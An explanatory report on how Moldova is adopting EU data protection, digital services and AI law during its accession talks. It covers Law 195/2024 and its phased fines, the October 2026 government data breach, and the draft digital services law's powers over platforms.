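# Moldova's adoption of EU data protection, digital services and AI law during accession talks

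## How the accession talks handle digital law

Moldova applied to join the European Union on 3 March 2022 and opened accession negotiations on 25 June 2024. To join, it must adopt and be able to apply all EU law, known as the acquis, which includes three digital regulations. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations may do with personal data. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online intermediaries and platforms, and the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose. Moldova is writing national versions of all three. Its data protection law has been in force since 23 August 2026, its digital services law is modelled on the DSA, and its government published a draft AI law for consultation on 24 November 2026.

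Accession talks are mostly about when and how a candidate country will apply EU law, and whether the EU believes it will do so. The candidate cannot bargain over what the GDPR requires. When the two sides opened the first group of chapters in June 2026, the European Union (2026) recorded in its common position that Moldova accepts the relevant acquis as it stood on 3 June 2026 and will be ready to implement it by the day it joins.

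### Why a candidate has to copy EU regulations

EU law comes mainly as directives and regulations. A directive sets a result that member states must reach, and each state writes its own law to reach it. A regulation applies directly in every member state, without a national law. The GDPR, the DSA and the AI Act are all regulations, so they would apply automatically in Moldova from the day it joins the EU.

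EU regulations apply directly only inside the EU. If a clinic in Chișinău mishandles its Moldovan patients' records today, a Moldovan judge needs a Moldovan law to act against it. A candidate country therefore writes the content of the regulations into national law, in full or in part, which EU officials call transposition. Once the country joins, the regulations themselves will have to replace most of the copied text.

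Adopting EU digital law before accession gives Moldova practice in enforcing it. A regulator has to hire staff, handle complaints and defend its decisions in court, sometimes unsuccessfully, before anyone can judge whether it works, and it can't start without a law to enforce. In its common position, the European Union encourages Moldova to align its policies and instruments with the EU's as closely as it can while it is still a candidate.

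In the same document, the EU pointed to the risks of "widespread fast-tracking of transposition of EU law" in Moldova. It asked the government to monitor systematically how recently adopted laws work in practice, and to protect the quality of law-making and the confidence of those affected. The concern is serious because building a regulator takes years, even though a parliament can pass a translated regulation in a few weeks.

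### From screening to provisional closure

The EU divides the acquis into 33 subject chapters, grouped into six clusters. The DSA and the AI Act both fall under Chapter 10, on digital transformation and media, which Moldovan documents often call by its older name, "information society and media". Chapter 10 belongs to Cluster 3, "competitiveness and inclusive growth", along with seven other chapters, including taxation, customs and research.

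Work on a chapter begins with screening, in which the European Commission and the candidate compare national law with the acquis. Moldova's bilateral screening meetings ran from July 2024 to September 2025. The Chapter 10 meeting lasted two days in Brussels. Cristina Gherasimov, the deputy prime minister for European integration, and Cătălina Plinschi, then a state secretary at the Ministry of Economic Development and Digitalization (the digitalisation ministry), led the Moldovan side, according to *Bilateral Screening for Chapter 10* by the state news agency Moldpres. The meeting took place before 23 May 2025, when Moldova finished screening for all of Cluster 3, according to the Government of Moldova's *The Republic of Moldova completed the analysis of the negotiation chapters* (2025).

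After screening, the candidate sends the EU a negotiating position, the EU replies with a common position agreed among its member states, and an intergovernmental conference opens all the chapters in the cluster at once. Moldova's first cluster opened about nine months after its last screening meeting. This was Cluster 1, "fundamentals", which opened on 15 June 2026, according to Moldpres' *Joint Declaration following the second EU - Republic of Moldova Summit*. Cluster 6, on external relations, followed in July. Clusters 2 and 3, and with them Chapter 10, opened on 13 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Enlargement* (2026). The four open clusters contain 24 of the 33 chapters. The other nine, on areas such as transport, energy, environment, agriculture and regional funds, had not opened by early November.

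An open chapter stays open until the candidate meets its closing benchmarks, the conditions that the EU writes into its common position. The chapters on the judiciary and on justice and home affairs also have interim benchmarks, and the EU closes no chapter in any cluster until it accepts that the candidate has met them. Closure is provisional, because under the principles that govern Moldova's talks, agreements on single chapters "may not be considered as final" until there is an overall agreement on all of them. The EU can therefore return to a closed chapter, and it may well have reason to in digital law, since the acquis keeps changing. After the last chapter, the member states must agree unanimously to conclude the talks, the European Parliament must consent, and every member state must ratify the accession treaty.

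The EU treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so it examines data protection mainly under Chapter 23, on the judiciary and fundamental rights, rather than with the rules on platforms and AI. Chapter 23 is part of Cluster 1, which opens first, stays open throughout and closes last, according to *Moldova and its European path*, an EU information page from EU4Moldova. The EU could therefore declare itself provisionally satisfied with Moldova's rules on platforms and AI fairly early and still be monitoring the country's data protection authority at the end.

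In June 2026, the EU found Moldova's legal framework for data protection "largely aligned" with the GDPR. It said work remained on the Law Enforcement Directive, which sets separate data protection rules for police and prosecutors, and on the capacities of the National Centre for Personal Data Protection. The negotiating chapters overlap, as the EU also raised the DSA under Chapter 23, in its remarks on freedom of expression and the media.

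### What the Commission found on Chapter 10

The Commission grades every candidate once a year on each chapter, using a five-step scale that runs from "early stage" up to "well advanced". In November 2025 it gave Moldova the second-lowest grade, "some level of preparation", for digital transformation and media, and found good progress over the year.

The European Commission's *Republic of Moldova 2025 Report* (2025) covers the twelve months to 1 September 2025. Moldova did best on the older and more technical parts of the chapter. The Commission found full alignment with the EU's first set of rules on electronic identification and trust services (electronic signatures and similar tools), broad alignment with the e-commerce directive, and enough progress on telecoms for Moldova to join the EU's "Roam Like at Home" area on 1 January 2026. Moldova was further behind on the newer laws. It had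 started work on a law to match the DSA, which the Commission said should continue. It was not aligned with the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restrains the largest platforms' market power, and was "not yet aligned" with the AI Act. The Commission did note that Moldova had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights and set up a sub-council on AI and data to advise on policy.

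Some of these findings seem to conflict with what Moldova had presented at the screening a few months earlier. Moldpres reported then that Moldova had transposed the EU's Open Data Directive, and it listed the transposition of two more EU acts among the achievements discussed: the regulation on fair dealing between platforms and the businesses that sell through them, and the regulation against geo-blocking (refusing online customers because of where they live). The Commission later found Moldova not aligned with any of the three. Its pages on Chapter 10 give no reason, but the platform-to-business rules suggest that unfinished implementation may be one. Moldova passed a law on this subject, Law 53/2025, and made the Competition Council responsible for it, but months later the government still listed writing the detailed rules and building up the Council's capacity as work ahead. A country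 can transpose an EU act and still not be aligned with it, and closing a chapter requires alignment.

The Commission made two recommendations on Chapter 10 for 2026, which the government repeats in *Capitolul 10*, its planning document for the chapter. The first is that Moldova should secure the institutional capacity to continue its digital strategy, above all to align its law with EU standards on data protection and cybersecurity. The second is that it should adopt and implement media and digital services laws that match the acquis, including the DSA and the European Media Freedom Act. Neither recommendation mentions the AI Act, although the Commission had noted the gap.

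The Commission published its next rating on 4 November 2026, in its 2026 enlargement package. *Republica Moldova a făcut progrese în drumul spre UE* (2026), a summary of the report by the Moldovan broadcaster PRO TV Chișinău, gives the rating for digitalisation as "moderately prepared", one step higher than the year before. The achievements PRO TV Chișinău highlights are the digitalisation of 78% of government services for business and cheap roaming. Neither has much to do with regulating platforms or AI, so the higher rating may not reflect progress in those areas. The draft AI law did not appear until twenty days after the report. According to the same summary, the Commission also warned that adopting laws is not enough if Moldova does not apply them effectively.

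The closing benchmarks will decide when Chapter 10 can close. They should be in the common position that the EU adopted before opening Cluster 3 in October 2026, but that document did not appear to be public as of early December 2026. The EU's common positions on Cluster 1 and Cluster 6, the latter issued on 10 July (European Union, 2026), are public despite the "LIMITE" marking that normally restricts circulation. For a sense of scale, the EU set Albania, which is further along, 19 closing benchmarks for Cluster 3 as a whole, according to European Movement Albania's *Cluster 3*. For Moldova, the 2025 recommendations make a benchmark on the DSA very likely. It is much harder to guess whether the EU will also require an AI law to be in force or accept an adopted law with a credible timetable.

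### The timetable

In June 2026 Michelle Ilie, the digitalisation ministry's state secretary for digitalisation and innovation, set the goal of provisionally closing Chapter 10 by the end of the year, as reported in Logos Press' *Moldova Aims to Close EU Digitalization Chapter by End of 2026*. The chapter had not yet opened at that point.

By mid-November the goal looked close to unreachable. The EU closes no chapters until it has given its verdict on the interim benchmarks for the rule of law, and it had not yet done so. *Mołdawia przed Ukrainą na ścieżce akcesyjnej do UE* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, reports that the enlargement commissioner, Marta Kos, told Moldova's parliament on 9 November that a positive assessment would come soon. It also reports that, under the roadmap attached to the Commission's 2026 package, Moldova would close up to 25 chapters in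 2027. Even if the assessment arrived at once, the Commission would still have to find that Moldova meets the benchmarks for Chapter 10, and every member state would have to agree, all within a few weeks. The AI law was also still at the consultation stage. Some time in 2027 is a more realistic date.

The 2027 plan is ambitious. Only 24 chapters are open, so Moldova must open at least one more cluster before it can close 25. If Moldova carries out the plan, OSW expects the talks could end in early 2028, which fits the government's target of finishing by 2028 and joining in 2030. However, Ţicudean notes in *Note bune de la UE pentru Moldova în 2026* that the Commission offered no possible end date for negotiations with Moldova or any other candidate.

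### Who does the work

Moldova's own plan for this is the National Accession Programme for 2025–2029, which the government adopted in May 2025. It schedules the laws Moldova has to pass and the related institutional steps. The government tracks the two separately in its *Progress Report on the National Programme for Accession 2025–2029* (2026). The government has since revised the programme to include the Commission's 2025 recommendations, according to Moldpres' *Moldovan government updates National Programme for Moldova's Accession to European Union*.

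The part on Chapter 10, which dates from late 2025, splits the subject into nine areas and spreads them over a good many bodies.

| Body | Role in Chapter 10, as of late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Digitalisation ministry | Coordinates the chapter; makes policy on digitalisation, open data, telecoms and cybersecurity; due to take on AI, semiconductors and trust services |
| ARCOM, the telecoms regulator | Regulates electronic communications and post; due to become coordinator for digital services |
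| Competition Council | Enforces the law on platforms' dealings with business users; due to take on the DMA |
| Electronic Governance Agency | Modernises public services and connects government IT systems |
| Cybersecurity Agency | Carries out cybersecurity policy |
| Security and Intelligence Service | Supervises electronic identification and trust services |
| Ministry of Culture | Makes media policy |
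| Audiovisual Council | Regulates broadcasting and on-demand media |
| Centre for Strategic Communication and Combating Disinformation | Counters disinformation and foreign interference |

Many of the steps in that table are still due to happen, and all of these concern the newest laws. The government acknowledged that Moldova had no authorities in place to supervise digital services and markets. It said the chapter's main challenges included preparing ARCOM for its new tasks and choosing and equipping the authorities responsible for AI policy.

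The ministry that coordinates this work is very small. Its directorates for IT and digitalisation and for electronic communications and post handle the chapter. The government put their combined staff at 16, although its post-by-post list shows 18 posts, three of them vacant, which would leave 15. Cybersecurity and telecoms had four posts each. Digital economy and e-commerce had one person, as did international cooperation and European integration. The only AI post was vacant. The government wrote that no ministry employee covered AI, semiconductors or trust services, and that the ministry would need more posts to take them on. Of the ministry's new fields, only open data had brought extra staff, two people.

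These figures are about a year old, and the ministry has since produced a draft AI law, so someone there has clearly been working on the subject. A small team can draft a law with borrowed experts and an EU text to work from, but supervision needs permanent staff. Moldova was hiring them slowly even where the law was already in force. The Cybersecurity Agency, for example, had filled 24 of its 44 planned posts. The government also had no funding yet for 225 million of the 613 million lei it estimated its 2025–2027 digital strategy would cost.

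EU funds can fill part of the gap, though not all of them depend on the state of Moldova's laws. The Digital Europe Programme, which funds areas such as supercomputing, AI, cybersecurity and digital skills, is open to candidate countries that sign an association agreement. Their companies, universities and public bodies can then compete for grants, except where the EU restricts a call on security grounds. Association does not require a finding that the country's digital law matches the acquis. The Growth Plan for Moldova, worth up to €1.9 billion over 2025–2027, is tied much more closely to reform, because the EU pays out as the government completes agreed steps. On 5 October 2026 the Commission released €157 million after approving 18 more reforms, which brought the total made available to €661 million, according to EU4Moldova.

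## The data protection law in force since August 2026

Until August 2026, Moldova's general data protection law was Law 133/2011. It followed the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, and it let people see, correct and erase the data that organisations held about them, according to the legal reference service DataGuidance. The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018, so from then on Moldova's law matched an EU act that no longer applied.

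Work on a new law began that year. *The law on personal data protection was adopted by the Moldovan Parliament*, an account by the European Business Association (EBA Moldova), mentions debates in a parliamentary committee and in a working group under the Ministry of Justice, and several position papers from the association's members. Parliament adopted Law 195/2024 on 25 July 2024. The official gazette published it on 23 August 2024, and it replaced Law 133 on 23 August 2026.

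Police and prosecutors had far less time to prepare. Law 195 does not cover the data that authorities use to prevent, investigate and prosecute crime, which the EU regulates through its Law Enforcement Directive. Parliament passed a separate law on these data, Law 160/2026, on 30 July 2026, and it took effect 24 days later, on 23 August. According to Moldpres' *Prelucrarea datelor cu caracter personal în scopul combaterii infracțiunilor*, people can ask an authority whether it has processed their data. The authority may refuse if an answer would obstruct an investigation, and the person can then turn to the National Centre for Personal Data Protection or to a court.

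In June 2026, the EU said Moldova still had work to do on the Law Enforcement Directive, which Law 160 addresses. The data protection centre (NCPDP) reports in *Parliament has adopted at second reading the draft law* that European Commission representatives reviewed the draft and gave a positive opinion.

### What controllers have to do

Most of the duties in Law 195 fall on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use personal data. It may be a clinic, a bank or a ministry. The text, Parlamentul Republicii Moldova's *Lege Nr. LP195/2024 privind protecția datelor cu caracter personal* (2024), gives a controller six possible legal bases for using someone's data:

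- the person's consent
- a contract with the person
- a legal obligation
- the protection of someone's vital interests
- a task in the public interest
- the controller's own legitimate interests, unless the person's rights outweigh them

Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests to process personal data in their official work. A controller that relies on consent must be able to prove it, and must make it as easy to withdraw as to give. Children can consent to online services from the age of 14. The GDPR sets the age at 16 but lets member states go as low as 13.

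Individuals can demand a copy of their data, have mistakes corrected, and in some cases have the data erased or moved to another provider. They can also object to certain uses, and the controller must always accept an objection to direct marketing. The controller normally has one month to reply, with two more for complicated requests.

People have the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine takes alone, for example on an online loan application, if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that legislation authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the controller must still let the person reach a human, put their case and contest the result. Controllers must also give meaningful information about the logic involved, and the draft AI law would add a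 right to an explanation.

A controller must assess the impact before starting anything likely to put people's rights at high risk, such as a large health database or systematic monitoring of public spaces. If the risk would stay high without further measures, the controller must consult the data protection centre, which has eight weeks to give advice and can take six more. Every public authority must appoint a data protection officer, except courts when they are judging cases. Companies must also appoint one if their main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The officer answers to top management, and the employer cannot dismiss them for doing the job.

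After a data leak, the controller must tell the centre within 72 hours of finding out, where possible, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay.

Data can move freely from Moldova to the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). For other countries, the centre can decide that protection is adequate. Otherwise the sender normally needs safeguards such as standard contract clauses, and may use either the centre's or the European Commission's.

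The law also applies to companies with no office in Moldova if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. These companies must normally appoint a local representative, but Law 195/2024 exempts those with an establishment or a representative in the EEA. A platform with its European headquarters in Dublin therefore does not need a representative in Moldova, and the centre has to deal with it remotely.

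### Is it a full transposition?

Law 195 closely resembles the GDPR, and each article from 5 to 50 covers the same subject in both texts. DataGuidance's statement that the law "fully transposes" the GDPR is about right for the duties of controllers and the rights of individuals, but too generous for the law as a whole.

The law had to leave out the GDPR's system for cooperation between national authorities, because Moldova can't take part in it before joining the EU. Much of the GDPR's enforcement depends on this system, in which a lead authority handles cross-border cases and the European Data Protection Board settles disputes. The Moldovan law instead gives the centre a general mandate to cooperate with foreign authorities, which is much weaker.

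Other differences from the GDPR were a matter of choice. A person must complain to the centre within a year of when they could have learned of a violation, and no later than three years after it happened, while the GDPR sets no such deadline. Parliament also exempted journalism, academic work and the arts where applying the law would be incompatible with publishing something in the public interest. The GDPR calls for exemptions of this kind, so the exemption itself is not a gap, but Parliament also barred the centre from supervising these cases, and anyone who feels wronged has to go to court. The GDPR lets each member state decide whether its authority can fine public bodies, and Moldova took the stricter option of allowing the centre to do so.

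The Moldovan law differs most from the GDPR in its fines. Both laws set two maximum levels. For breaches of organisational duties, such as those on security, impact assessments and breach notification, the Moldovan maximum is 1 million lei or 1% of a company's turnover in the previous year. For breaches of the basic principles, individuals' rights or the transfer rules, it is 2 million lei or 2%. The GDPR's maximums are €10 million or 2% and €20 million or 4%. Under both laws, the higher of the two amounts applies to a company. Moldova's percentages are half the EU's, but its fixed sums are 200 times smaller, at about 20 lei to the euro.

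Law 195/2024 also phases in the fines. In the first year after the law took effect, a company pays 10% of the fine the centre sets, rising to 40% in the second year and the full amount from the third. For more serious breaches, the maximum fine before this reduction is 2 million lei or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 500 million lei (about €25 million) therefore faces a maximum of 10 million lei before the reduction.

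| When the fine falls | Most the company could pay |
|---|---|
| First year, to 22 August 2027 | 1 million lei (about €50,000) |
| Second year, to 22 August 2028 | 4 million lei (about €200,000) |
| From 23 August 2028 | 10 million lei (about €500,000) |
| The same company under the GDPR | €20 million |

Four per cent of this company's turnover would be only €1 million, so the GDPR's fixed sum sets the EU ceiling. The gap is much narrower for companies with turnover above €500 million, because the percentage then sets the ceiling under both laws and Moldova's full ceiling is half the EU's. This assumes both laws count the same turnover. The GDPR counts worldwide turnover, while Law 195 uses the definition in Moldova's competition law.

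Lower fines can reasonably be defended in a poorer country whose companies are new to these rules, and EU authorities rarely impose fines near their own maximum. But being outside the EU did not force Parliament to set them this low. The EU's phrase from June 2026, "largely aligned", describes the law more accurately than "fully transposes".

### Guidance, staff and independence

The two-year delay was meant to give organisations time to adapt, but they spent much of it without the detailed rules. In early 2026 Carolina Bugaian, who heads the European Business Association in Moldova and the telecoms company Moldcell, warned that the law would take effect in less than eight months and "the secondary legislation is still to come", according to EBA Moldova's *Carolina Bugaian, EBA President, Moldcell CEO participated*. The association's members also expected trouble finding experienced data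 protection officers, answering individuals' requests across many old databases, and checking the cloud providers and other suppliers that handle data for them.

Law 195 obliged the centre to approve the necessary secondary acts before 23 August 2026. These include a list of the activities that always need an impact assessment and standard clauses for contracts with suppliers. The centre's known publications since the warning are mostly explanatory. They include NCPDP's *Îndrumări/explicații în vederea aplicării corecte a Legii nr. 195/2024* (2026), published in February, and a leaflet for organisations, NCPDP's *Legea nr. 195/2024 privind protecția datelor cu caracter personal* (2026), published in March. They help small companies understand the law, but they can't replace the binding acts. In early December 2026, it was still unclear how many of the binding acts the centre had approved.

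On paper the centre is fairly independent. Parliament chooses the director through an open competition for a single seven-year term, and the director may not belong to a political party or take outside instructions. Victoria Muntean held the post in July 2026, according to EU4Moldova's *Data protection in the Republic of Moldova marks new era* (2026). The dismissal rules are the weak point, because a majority of all members of parliament can remove the director for a "serious breach" of duties and the same majority can appoint a successor.

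The director now sets the number of staff and draws up the budget, but the money comes from the state budget and the law guarantees no minimum staffing or funding. The centre can therefore create posts that it cannot afford to fill. In June 2026 the EU was concerned about the centre's capacity, which depends on resources that Law 195 does not secure.

From April to June 2026, before the new law took effect, the centre opened 71 checks and issued 59 decisions, 25 of which found violations, according to NCPDP's *Newsletter No. 26* (2026). It also sent 33 reports of offences to court, because under the old system it could not impose the penalty itself. The power to do so is probably the biggest the centre gains from the new law, and a company that disagrees with a decision must now challenge it in court. An investigation can last six months, or twelve in complicated cases, and the centre must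 give both sides 30 days to comment on a draft decision.

When the law took effect, the centre played down the fines. "Sanctions represent a liability mechanism, not the purpose of the law," it said, according to Moldpres' *New rules on personal data protection enter into force in Moldova* (2026). It stressed training and prevention, and pointed out that it can order a controller to fix a problem without imposing a fine. This approach is sensible for a small shop with a badly kept customer list, but less obviously right for a large organisation that has had two years to prepare.

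### The October 2026 data breach

The centre's first major case came two months after the law took effect and involved a state organisation. Between 19 and 23 October 2026, attackers extracted data from government digital services. The Electronic Governance Agency, which runs shared government IT systems, linked the stolen data to about 750,000 personal identification numbers, in a country of roughly 2.4 million people. The data may include photographs, health information, bank accounts, tax debts and details of family members, though not all of these for every person, according to PRO TV Chișinău's *Cine răspunde pentru datele personale ale moldovenilor, după atacul cibernetic* (2026).

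The agency notified the centre, as the law requires. On 28 October the prime minister, Vasile Tofan, announced the dismissal of the agency's head. By 31 October the centre had opened an investigation into whether the institutions involved had met their legal duties (Popa, 2026, *CNPDCP investighează extragerea neautorizată a datelor asociate cu aproximativ 750.000 de IDNP-uri*). Prosecutors in Chișinău also opened a criminal case, according to Moldpres (*Procuratura a inițiat un dosar penal după atacul cibernetic*).

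Notifying the victims took longer. Eight days after the extraction stopped, the agency was still removing duplicates from its lists and preparing a way to notify people individually, according to PRO TV Chișinău's *Atacurile cibernetice continuă, dar fără noi furturi de date* (2026). The law allows a public announcement instead if individual notices would take disproportionate effort, and the breach was already national news. But someone who reads that there were 750,000 victims still doesn't know whether they are one of them, or whether the thieves have their bank details.

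The case also shows how small the fines are in the first year. For a public body with no turnover, the ceiling is 2 million lei, and the first-year discount cuts it to 200,000 lei, or about €10,000. Europa Liberă Moldova's *Statul, bun de plată?* warned that the state institutions risk fines in the millions of lei. The law does not specify whether the discount depends on the date of the breach or the date of the fine. If it depends on the date of the fine, a decision after August 2027 could bring a fine of up to 800,000 lei, still below the article's figure. Any fine would also go to the state budget, so it would do little more than transfer money within the public sector.

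An order to repair the systems by a set deadline would probably achieve more. The courts might also achieve more, because anyone who suffers material or moral damage from a violation can claim compensation, which is not reduced in the law's first year. As of early December 2026, the centre did not appear to have announced a decision in the case or any fine under the new law.

### Chapter 23 and adequacy

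In November 2025 the European Commission rated Moldova as having "some level of preparation" for Chapter 23 as a whole, with some progress over the year. That rating also covers judges, corruption and prisons, so it is a weak measure of data protection. The June 2026 finding that the framework was "largely aligned" is more specific, but it came before Law 195 took effect and before Parliament passed Law 160. It concerned legal texts, and the October breach has since given the EU some evidence of how the law works in practice.

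The European Commission can adopt a separate adequacy decision if it finds that a country outside the EEA protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. Companies in the EU can then send data there without extra safeguards. As well as the country's data protection law, the Commission considers the rule of law, the access that police and intelligence services have to data, whether people can get redress, and whether an independent authority works effectively. A country can therefore copy the GDPR closely and still not qualify. Lower fines would not rule Moldova out by themselves, since its protection need not be identical to the EU's, but an authority that never used its powers would be a serious problem.

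Moldova had no adequacy decision in late 2025, according to DataGuidance, and in February 2026 the centre's guidance still described recognition as an aim of the new law. There was no sign of a decision by early December. Data therefore can't flow freely from the EU to Moldova, though it can flow freely from Moldova to the EU. If a French company hires an accounting firm in Chișinău to run its payroll, it normally needs standard contract clauses and has to check that Moldovan law and practice allow the firm to honour them.

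An adequacy decision would remove that cost, but Moldova will no longer need one if it joins the EU in 2030, as its government plans.

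## The digital services law and the limits of national power over platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers companies that carry, store or display other people's content online. It keeps an older EU rule that a company hosting illegal content can be liable for it only if the company knows the content is illegal and fails to act promptly. The DSA adds duties that grow with a service's role and size. An internet provider must name a contact point and report on any content it restricts. A hosting company must also let people report illegal content, and give reasons when it removes something. Platforms, which display users' content to the public, must also handle appeals, label advertising and protect minors. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have the heaviest duties. Every year they must assess the risks their services create, including risks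 to elections, and reduce them.

Each member state has a digital services coordinator that supervises the companies based there. The European Commission supervises the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. For example, only the Commission, not Romania's coordinator, can fine TikTok for ignoring the risks to a Romanian election. Moldova has to enforce its national version of the law without the Commission.

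### The bill and its status

The government's accession plan for 2024–2027 called for a law to match the DSA. The digitalisation ministry drafted one with help from a USAID programme and opened a public consultation at the end of April 2025, according to *New Digital Law Marks Safety Milestone for Moldova* (INHOPE, 2025). The text, *Lege privind serviciile digitale* (Ministerul Dezvoltării Economice și Digitalizării, 2025), has 72 articles, and the ministry presents it as a partial transposition.

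Progress since then has been slow, and in early 2026 the ministry was still finishing the bill. According to Ciobanu in *#EUexplained. Digital Services Act (DSA)*, the ministry planned to register the bill in April and expected adoption around September. The Government of Moldova's timetable for Chapter 10 gives October 2026 for adoption.

On 10 October 2026 Moldova still had no digital services law in force. Liliana Vițu, head of the Centre for Strategic Communication and Combating Disinformation, said platforms had "no obligation" towards the country's information space (Pro TV, *Republica Moldova, fără pârghii directe pentru eliminarea conținutului de pe marile platforme*, 2026). In early December it was still unclear whether Parliament had adopted the bill. Under the 2025 draft, the law would enter into force six months after publication, so even if adopted on schedule it would not apply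 before spring 2027.

The bill may also have changed substantially since the 2025 draft, which covers global platforms as well as Moldovan ones. Ciobanu reports that officials now want to regulate national platforms and leave companies such as Meta and Google to the Commission. But officials have been inconsistent. According to Rudenko's *"Information garbage" has gotten out of control*, Michelle Iliev, the ministry's state secretary, said in a television interview that the law "provides regulation for large platforms". The 2025 draft therefore shows what the ministry first wanted, but the final law could be much narrower.

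### What the 2025 draft contains

Under the 2025 draft, anyone can report content they believe is illegal to the company that hosts it. The report must give reasons and the exact web address, along with the sender's name and email unless it concerns the sexual abuse of children. The company must confirm that it received the report, decide on it in good time and tell the sender the result. If it removes a post, it must tell the author why and explain how to appeal.

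Platforms above a certain size must also run an internal appeals system, with qualified staff supervising its decisions. A user who loses an appeal can turn to an independent body certified by the telecoms regulator, ARCOM. That body normally has 90 days to propose a solution, but it cannot force the platform to accept it.

ARCOM can also grant the status of "trusted flagger" to organisations with proven skill in finding illegal content, and platforms must deal with their reports first. SigurOnline, a Moldovan hotline for reporting online abuse of children, welcomed this in its article for INHOPE, the international network of such hotlines. It also supported the rules on minors, which require platforms open to minors to protect their privacy and safety and forbid showing them advertising based on profiling. Platforms do not have to collect extra personal data to find out a user's age.

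The ministry's explanatory note, *Nota de fundamentare la proiectul de Lege privind serviciile digitale*, cites INHOPE figures that attribute 84% of the distribution of abuse material to image-hosting sites and 4% to a group of services that includes social networks and forums. For this problem, the duty on every hosting company to accept reports probably matters more than the special rules for platforms.

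The draft's transparency rules require platforms to show who paid for an advertisement and explain why their systems recommend one post over another. The largest platforms must also publish reports in Romanian every six months, including how many moderators they assign to Moldova and which languages those moderators know. Outsiders could then check whether a platform popular in Moldova has moderators who can read what people post there.

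ARCOM, which the draft calls by its earlier name, ANRCETI, is the coordinator. Twelve other bodies, including the Central Electoral Commission, the Security and Intelligence Service and the food safety agency, supervise their own fields. Only ARCOM can impose fines under the law. It can also charge the largest platforms an annual fee of up to 0.3% of their net income from Moldova, and ask the government for money if the fees do not cover its costs.

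The ministry softened the DSA most for Moldovan companies. The EU exempts platforms from most platform duties if they have fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. The Moldovan draft raises the limits to 250 staff and either a turnover of 960 million lei (about €48 million) or a balance sheet of 840 million lei. The ministry explained that Moldova's existing definition of a small or medium-sized business would not protect national companies enough. Few Moldovan platforms are likely to exceed the new limits, so if the law ends up covering only national platforms and keeps this exemption, its rules on appeals, trusted flaggers and minors will apply to very few companies.

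Platforms with at least 400,000 monthly users in Moldova lose the exemption once ARCOM designates them as very large. A popular classified ads site with a few dozen employees could reach that number, and would then go from having few duties to nearly all of them. The ministry chose 400,000 to match the EU's threshold of about 10% of the population, but 400,000 is about 17% of Moldova's population.

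The maximum fine is 6% of turnover, as in the DSA, but the draft counts only turnover from services in Moldova. Suppose a company earns €100 billion worldwide and €10 million of that in Moldova. The Commission could fine it up to €6 billion, and ARCOM up to €600,000.

The Competition Council enforces Law 53/2025, which is meant to give businesses that sell through platforms transparent terms, fair treatment and effective ways to complain. In that field, it takes precedence over the digital services law. For example, a guesthouse that disappears from a booking site would rely on Law 53/2025, but the digital services law would apply if the site deleted a guest's review.

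### A fake-account network before an election

Suppose a week before a Moldovan election, several hundred fake Facebook accounts start spreading a false report that polling stations have moved. Facebook had about 1.3 million users in Moldova in early 2024, so the report could reach a large part of the electorate. How the authorities can respond depends on which rules are in force.

| Rules | What Moldovan authorities can do | What obliges Facebook to act for users in Moldova |
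|---|---|---|
| As of October 2026 | Report the accounts to Facebook; notify the Commission | Only its own terms of use |
| 2025 draft | Order the removal of illegal posts; demand crisis measures; block access; impose fines | Moldovan law |
| Plan limited to national platforms | Report the accounts to Facebook; notify the Commission | Only its own terms of use |
| After accession | Order the removal of illegal posts; ask the Commission to investigate | The DSA |

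As Vițu described the system in October 2026, her centre looks for signs of coordination, such as a message that goes viral within an hour. The centre deals with Google and with Facebook's owner, Meta, while the Security and Intelligence Service deals with TikTok. Officials fill in a reporting form, and the company decides whether the accounts break its rules. Facebook's own rules ban fake accounts, but Moldovan law does not require it to remove them before election day.

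ARCOM can also notify the Commission, which, according to Ciobanu, then alerts the company and later passes back its response. An alert from the authority that supervises Meta surely gets more attention than a form from Chișinău. But the DSA protects people in the EU, and the Commission can't use it to punish a failure that affects only users in Moldova. However, many Moldovan voters live in the EU, and if the same accounts mislead one of them in Milan, the DSA applies to the service that voter uses.

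The 2025 draft gives the authorities much more formal power. The Central Electoral Commission, for example, could send Facebook a removal order that lists the posts and explains which law they break. It could not order removal just because a statement is false or an account is fake, since neither is necessarily illegal. Facebook would have ten days to report whether it had complied, by which time the election in this case would be over.

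ARCOM can act faster by declaring a serious threat to an election a crisis and requiring Facebook to take measures against it, although Facebook chooses which ones. It can also order interim measures for up to 30 days, including removing the content or blocking access to a website or app. A fine would be hard to collect because the company is based in Dublin and, as under the data protection law, would not need a representative in Moldova. Moldovan internet providers could block Facebook quickly, but this would cut off more than a million people from it because of a few hundred accounts.

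The draft gives ARCOM more power over global platforms on systemic risks, such as election manipulation, than a national coordinator has inside the EU, where the Commission handles those risks. Most of the law would expire when Moldova joins. ARCOM would then lose its own powers over the largest platforms, but the Commission could act on its complaints for Moldovan users.

The parliamentary election of September 2025 provides only limited evidence of how well the present arrangements work. Ciobanu reports that the notification route through ARCOM began that year. Vițu said Telegram wanted no contact with the Moldovan authorities, including over their requests about the election. Neither gives the number of notifications sent or accounts removed, but Telegram's refusal shows that the authorities had few other options when a company ignored them.

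### The dispute over online speech

The government cites foreign interference and harm to children as reasons for regulation. Vițu cited posts urging Moldovan citizens to join the Russian army. In its note, the ministry warns about bot farms, which manipulate a platform's algorithms to spread a message further, and about political advertising aimed at narrow groups of voters. Iliev said that AI had made the problem worse for children, and that users often did not know where to complain.

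Iliev also said the government did not plan to ban any platform in 2026. The ministry wants to build what it calls a "digital shield", which includes training teachers to notice when a child is in trouble and teaching parents more about the internet. Parents and teachers were already taking part in consultations on this under the president's office.

The ministry also argues that the bill would protect free speech. Platforms remove lawful posts by mistake, including educational material and evidence from war zones, and users often have no effective way to object. The draft would give users reasons for a removal and a right to appeal it. It would also let authorities order a platform to restore a post that it wrongly removed as illegal.

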